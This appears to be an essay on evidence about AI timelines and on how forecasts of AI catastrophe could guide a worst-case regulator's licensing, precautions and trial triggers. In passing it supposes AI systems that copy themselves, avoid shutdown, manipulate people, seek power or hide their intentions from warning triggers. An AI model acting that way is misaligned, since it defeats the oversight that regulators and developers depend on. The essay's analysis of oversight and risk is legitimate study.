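In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 50% over thirty years implies only about 4.5% for the first two. Todd, who expected faster progress than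 most, had given it 7% by the end of 2027.

This refutes very long timelines for that milestone, but it is weaker evidence about whose general view of AI is right. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a survey in which the top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30%. If the chance is the same each year, those figures imply about 10.5% and 2.4% a year, so a solution in the first or second year was only four or five times as probable on the faster view. A relative-likelihood cut-off of a tenth would keep both views in the set.

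AI has also passed milestones in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

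Someone can accept all this and still expect AI to take decades to replace human researchers. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. That length had begun to double every 3.5 months instead of every seven. Two of the explanations it offers are compatible with long timelines: AI might master the benchmarks without reaching general human ability, or the fast pace might be temporary. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test that supports the first explanation. Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

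### How much AI research AI already does

A small, static share of AI research done by AI would count against very short timelines, and a large, growing share would count against very long ones.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The company's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

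Outsiders can't easily check the ratings a company's models give the company's work, although Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. The trend is also hard to extrapolate. From March to August, the share grew by about five percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 100% in November 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the March and August values would reach 90% in January 2027.

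The share also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop, says some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect use to grow, so growth alone is little evidence for one view over the other.

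The speed of AI progress is more informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

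That would be strong evidence against a prior on which AI can't speed up AI research much. But progress has accelerated for other reasons before. Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR attributes most of the acceleration this time to automation, but its reasons are not public because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

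Staff estimates can't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's employees informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, but METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey by the company and gave reasons to distrust such figures, including small samples, question framing and people's difficulty giving calibrated answers.

### Limits on chips, energy and experiments

The shortest timelines might be impossible if AI research needs something that automation can't supply quickly. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows what this implies. If overall progress is to double while computing power for training grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally,

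speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must therefore increase by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the increase needed by now may be about tenfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had guessed that speeding up researchers about fivefold would be enough to double overall progress.

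In this model, a shortage of chips makes very short timelines harder to achieve but does not exclude them, because a hundredfold increase in labour would still make algorithms improve ten times as fast on the same chips. A firm limit has to come from something labour cannot replace. For example, suppose a milestone takes four three-month training runs, and researchers need the results of each run to design the next. The milestone is then at least a year away, however many AI researchers a company has. Proof of this would be possibility-excluding evidence against every prior that puts the milestone sooner.

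The public evidence about limits is much weaker. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow AI progress, not counting any speedup from automated research. An electricity shortage would also slow progress by limiting how many chips companies can run, but companies could still find better algorithms for the chips they already have.

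OpenAI says that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of researchers' activity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most useful evidence for excluding the shortest timelines, and a regulator could get it without waiting another year. Mowshowitz recommends that Congress subpoena it.

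### The newest forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather use only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

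In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, even their fastest model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they later inferred from METR's report. If a rival model had given it more than 40%, a cut-off at a tenth of the rival's probability would have excluded theirs.

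Lifland and colleagues kept their main model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. Matching the November estimate alone gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date depends on the futures that were least likely under the model, and they have not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

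A larger panel expects much slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, before METR's report. The survey asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, experts put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, and their median date was 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a probability of roughly 20% by 2039.

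### How earlier forecasts fared

Earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they overestimated it. The first four rows of the table come from Epoch AI, which scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The fifth comes from the Forecasting Research Institute panel, and the last is a forecast by superforecasters that Todd reports.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
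| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
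| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

But some aggressive forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development they had helped to write, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd says AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for what they expected in six would have worked well.

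Long-range forecasts have also been unstable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

These records are evidence against forecasts of slow benchmark progress, but they barely help distinguish between short and long timelines. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, people who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that the scores mean much.

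Testing the forecasts directly will take years. Suppose the fast forecasters give a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive in 2027, and the same chance for each later year if it has not yet arrived. The expert panel's 20% chance by 2039, spread evenly, is about 1.7% a year. If 2027 ends without such AI, the likelihood ratio of the fast forecast to the panel's will be 0.51, and each further year without it will multiply the ratio by 0.51 again. A cut-off of a tenth would therefore keep the fast forecast in the set until the end of 2030.

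## How much real AI forecasts can tell a worst-case regulator

A regulator with a top prior of 25% and a 1% threshold grants the licence only if it receives reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio above 33. Researchers have published several large collections of AI risk forecasts since 2022, but none shows evidence that strong. Forecasts are more useful to a maximin regulator when it is choosing between precautions, picking tests or deciding when to stop a trial.

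### Forecasts of catastrophe

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, who have exceptionally good records on short-range questions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to the long-range questions.

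Few of the forecasters changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the 5th and 95th percentiles across both groups as about one in a million and 37%.

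How strong a forecast the regulator needs before it will license depends heavily on which of these figures it takes as its top prior. With the superforecasters' median, it would license without any forecast. It would need a ratio above 3 with the AI experts' median, about 14 with 12%, and above 58 with 37%.

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since set up a standing panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table combines the experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with the unconditional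 ones from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | Unconditional | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030.

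These medians also give a rough idea of how reassuring slow progress would be. Learning that progress will be slow lowers the experts' figure for 2100 from 5% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. This calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's opinions. The same evidence would lower the regulator's 25% prior to about 11%.

The Institute now publishes forecasts by AI models too. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the human experts' forecasts. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Assuming that AI would advance faster over the next six months than they had forecast raised the models' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of only 1.42.

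Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their definitions. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) reports that a group of 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. It counted anything that killed over a million people or lost $100 billion as catastrophic, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 0.3% by 2030 was for the deaths of 800 million people. The panel also gave high probabilities for a smaller event. Its median expert saw a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

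### What a stated probability leaves out

A forecast of 0.38% might seem to settle the matter, since it is below the 1% threshold. But a stated probability mixes the forecaster's evidence with whatever the forecaster believed beforehand, and the regulator can use only the evidence. Consider three forecasters who all now say 0.38%:

| Forecaster's probability before seeing the evidence | Likelihood ratio of the evidence |
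| --- | --- |
| 25% | 87 |
| 1% | 2.6 |
| 0.38% | 1 |

The forecaster who started at 25% has found evidence that would justify a licence, while the one who started at 0.38% has found none and only has a different prior from the regulator's pessimist. Since few people in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, I suspect most of their final figures are closer to the bottom row than the top one. A regulator could find out by asking forecasters what their initial estimates were and why they changed them. Even a ratio of 87 would count in full only if the forecaster had weighed the evidence correctly and the regulator had not already seen it.

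The regulator could instead ask how often the forecaster reassures about safe systems and how often about catastrophic ones. In the licensing case, for example, a forecaster who reassures about 90% of safe systems must reassure about fewer than 2.7% of catastrophic ones. To be 95% confident of that, the regulator would need to see the forecaster raise the alarm before 109 catastrophes in a row. No such catastrophe has happened, so any estimate of the forecaster's reliability has to come from forecasts about other things.

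### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
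| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are surely not independent, because one mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, could explain all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, and a pruning rule with a cut-off of a tenth would discard the superforecasters' view.

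They probably also provide little evidence about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of existential risk. Individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, although the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

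Before these results, anyone using the tournament had to guess whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 analysis, preferred the superforecasters, partly because of the "scant evidence" from earlier comparisons with experts. An analyst with a single prior can now shift some weight back to the experts, but a maximin regulator assigns no weights and can only decide whether the experts' higher figures are credible enough to stay in the set.

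Some newer forecasts concern danger more directly. The survey of 421 people that Epoch AI scored also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents underestimated how much AI could help a novice with CBRN weapons, even though three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every job.

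Forecasters also missed the recent progress in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. In summer 2026, leading forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at 5% (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September, as Todd reports. But some of the panel's low answers had little to do with AI's abilities, because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panellists thought this made an early date almost impossible.

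Suppose a forecaster answered all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions correctly, and suppose, very generously, that each question was a fair test of whether the forecaster gives false reassurance about AI catastrophes. At 95% confidence, the forecaster's error rate could still be as high as 7.6%, so a regulator that assumes the worst case for reliability would use a ratio of about 12. If only the four AI questions are relevant, the error rate could be as high as 53% and the ratio as low as 1.7.

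Ranking forecasters is difficult even with ordinary questions that resolve within months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes a contest in which ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

### Questions that could change a pessimist's mind

If a bare probability is weak evidence, a regulator might do better to ask what would change the forecaster's mind. In their 2023 study of sceptical and concerned participants, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change either side's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that resolving this question would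 narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who starts at 25%. One answer to a question has a 20% chance and would lower the estimate to 6.2%. The other would raise it to 29.7%. The reassuring answer has a likelihood ratio of about 5. Two such answers, if independent, would lower a 25% prior to 1.3%, just above the threshold, and three would justify the licence. But three reassuring answers are improbable under that prior, and questions about the same technology are unlikely to be independent.

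In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds, and did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

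Even a ninefold increase leaves a very small score small. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was as a percentage of the maximum, set by a question that would reveal whether the extinction happens. The best popular question scored 0.28%. The best question from the interviews scored 6.34% and asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A regulator would want to act before learning that answer. The sample was also tiny, and the forecasters made difficult judgements about remote events very quickly.

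The scores measure how far an answer moves people's beliefs on average, which can be a poor guide for a maximin regulator. The weaker forecaster from the licensing case has a ratio of 9. Under the 25% prior, its forecast moves the probability of catastrophe by an average of 30 percentage points but is worth nothing to the regulator. A very strict test that passes only 4.5% of safe systems and 0.1% of catastrophic ones would move the probability by less than 2 points on average, because almost every system fails. But a pass has a ratio of 45, so the test is worth about 0.009. The scores would still rank the forecast far above the test.

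### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction. They cite the lack of past cases, theory and usable track records, and add that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. For example, if someone who is good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should start preparing.

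Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, but only a small one for exaggerating a tiny risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of their range.

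These biases would matter more under maximin than under most rules, because the regulator uses the highest credible figure. But in the forecasts that could be scored, forecasters mostly erred the other way, expecting AI's abilities to grow more slowly than they did. That doesn't show that they underestimate the risk of extinction. The later results also weaken one of the essay's side claims, that if we trust either group, it should be the forecasting specialists.

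If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts contain no information, every forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1. A maximin regulator that started with a 25% prior therefore keeps it and refuses the licence. Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose the refusal because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but their argument implies that forecasts can't justify permitting AI either.

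They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Maximin over a range of priors requires this too, because it scores each policy by its expected payoff under the least favourable prior. Better information security at AI companies, for instance, could help whether the risk is negligible or high.

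Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as economic effects or results on good benchmarks, where forecasters can build up a record. Forecasters say they also help companies and officials compare safeguards and decide what to measure. Much of this advice is confidential, so outsiders can't judge its quality, but it doesn't depend on knowing the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how policies change the risk, and a policy might clearly reduce a risk even if the size of that risk is unknown.

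### Choosing between precautions

Suppose the regulator has refused the licence, but similar systems are already in use elsewhere. The regulator expects them to do serious harm, either through failures of power grids and other infrastructure or through military systems. The Forecasting Research Institute panel ranked infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the most likely sources of a major harm event, followed by military systems. The regulator can spend its budget on protecting infrastructure, controlling military AI, or both. The payoffs in this example are invented.

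| Policy | Harm comes through infrastructure | Harm comes through military systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect infrastructure | −10 | −100 |
| Control military AI | −100 | −10 |
| Split the budget | −40 | −40 |

The regulator's priors for the chance that the harm comes through infrastructure range from 20% to 80%. Concentrating the budget on either danger has a lowest expected payoff of −82, so the maximin regulator splits the budget and gets −40.

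Now a forecaster predicts the source of the harm and is right 90% of the time, whichever source it is. The likelihood ratio is 9, the same as for the weaker forecast in the licensing case. Spending the whole budget where the forecaster advises has an expected payoff of

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19

under every prior. The forecast is worth 21 to the maximin regulator. It would still follow the advice if it waited for the forecast and then applied maximin afresh, because the lowest expected payoff of doing so is about −38.

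A ratio above 2 would be enough for a regulator that commits to the plan in advance, and a ratio above 8 for one that decides afterwards. Both thresholds are far below 33 because the possible loss is smaller relative to the possible gain. Compared with splitting the budget, following good advice saves 30 and following bad advice loses 60, whereas granting a licence risks losing 99 to gain 1.

Forecasts that compare policies have problems of their own. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, in Alexander's judgement, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. A conditional forecast can also mislead even when it is accurate. Catastrophes may be more common in futures where governments restrict AI, simply because governments impose restrictions when they see danger coming. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using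 the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can separate cause from correlation. They can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

### Choosing tests and setting triggers

Only the most pessimistic prior keeps a maximin regulator from granting a licence, so the regulator should fund tests that could satisfy the pessimists. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the questions most informative to the concerned participants tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that reassures only the sceptics can't change the regulator's refusal.

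Forecasts can also help the regulator decide which test to fund. Suppose it can fund one of two tests, and either would be as informative as the better forecaster in the licensing case, so a finished test is worth 0.18. Forecasters put the chance of being ready next year at 40% to 60% for an alignment audit and 10% to 20% for a new interpretability tool. The audit is then worth at least 0.072 and the tool at most 0.036, so the regulator can choose the audit without settling on an exact probability for either. Forecasters can also build up a record on whether projects finish on time.

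Another use is to decide in advance what would end a trial. The trial licence described earlier gains 0.2 if the system is safe and loses 2 if it is not, which under the 25% prior is an expected payoff of −0.35. Suppose the regulator adds a trigger, some warning sign that stops the trial at once. If the trigger never stops a safe system, and stops four in five catastrophic ones before they do any harm, the expected payoff becomes

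0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.05

The maximin regulator can now grant the trial without any reassuring forecast. Alarms were worthless when the regulator would have refused anyway, but here they make the trial acceptable. That requires the trigger to catch more than 70% of catastrophic systems in time, and a system that hides its intentions might not set it off.

Conditional forecasts are one way to look for suitable warning signs. Experts in the study by McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be informative if developers had to disable or destroy an AI after it gathered resources, manipulated people or otherwise sought power. For a trial, the regulator would want an earlier sign.

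The wording of a trigger matters as much as the choice of event. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because both models had already been released, so a trigger with the same wording would not have gone off.
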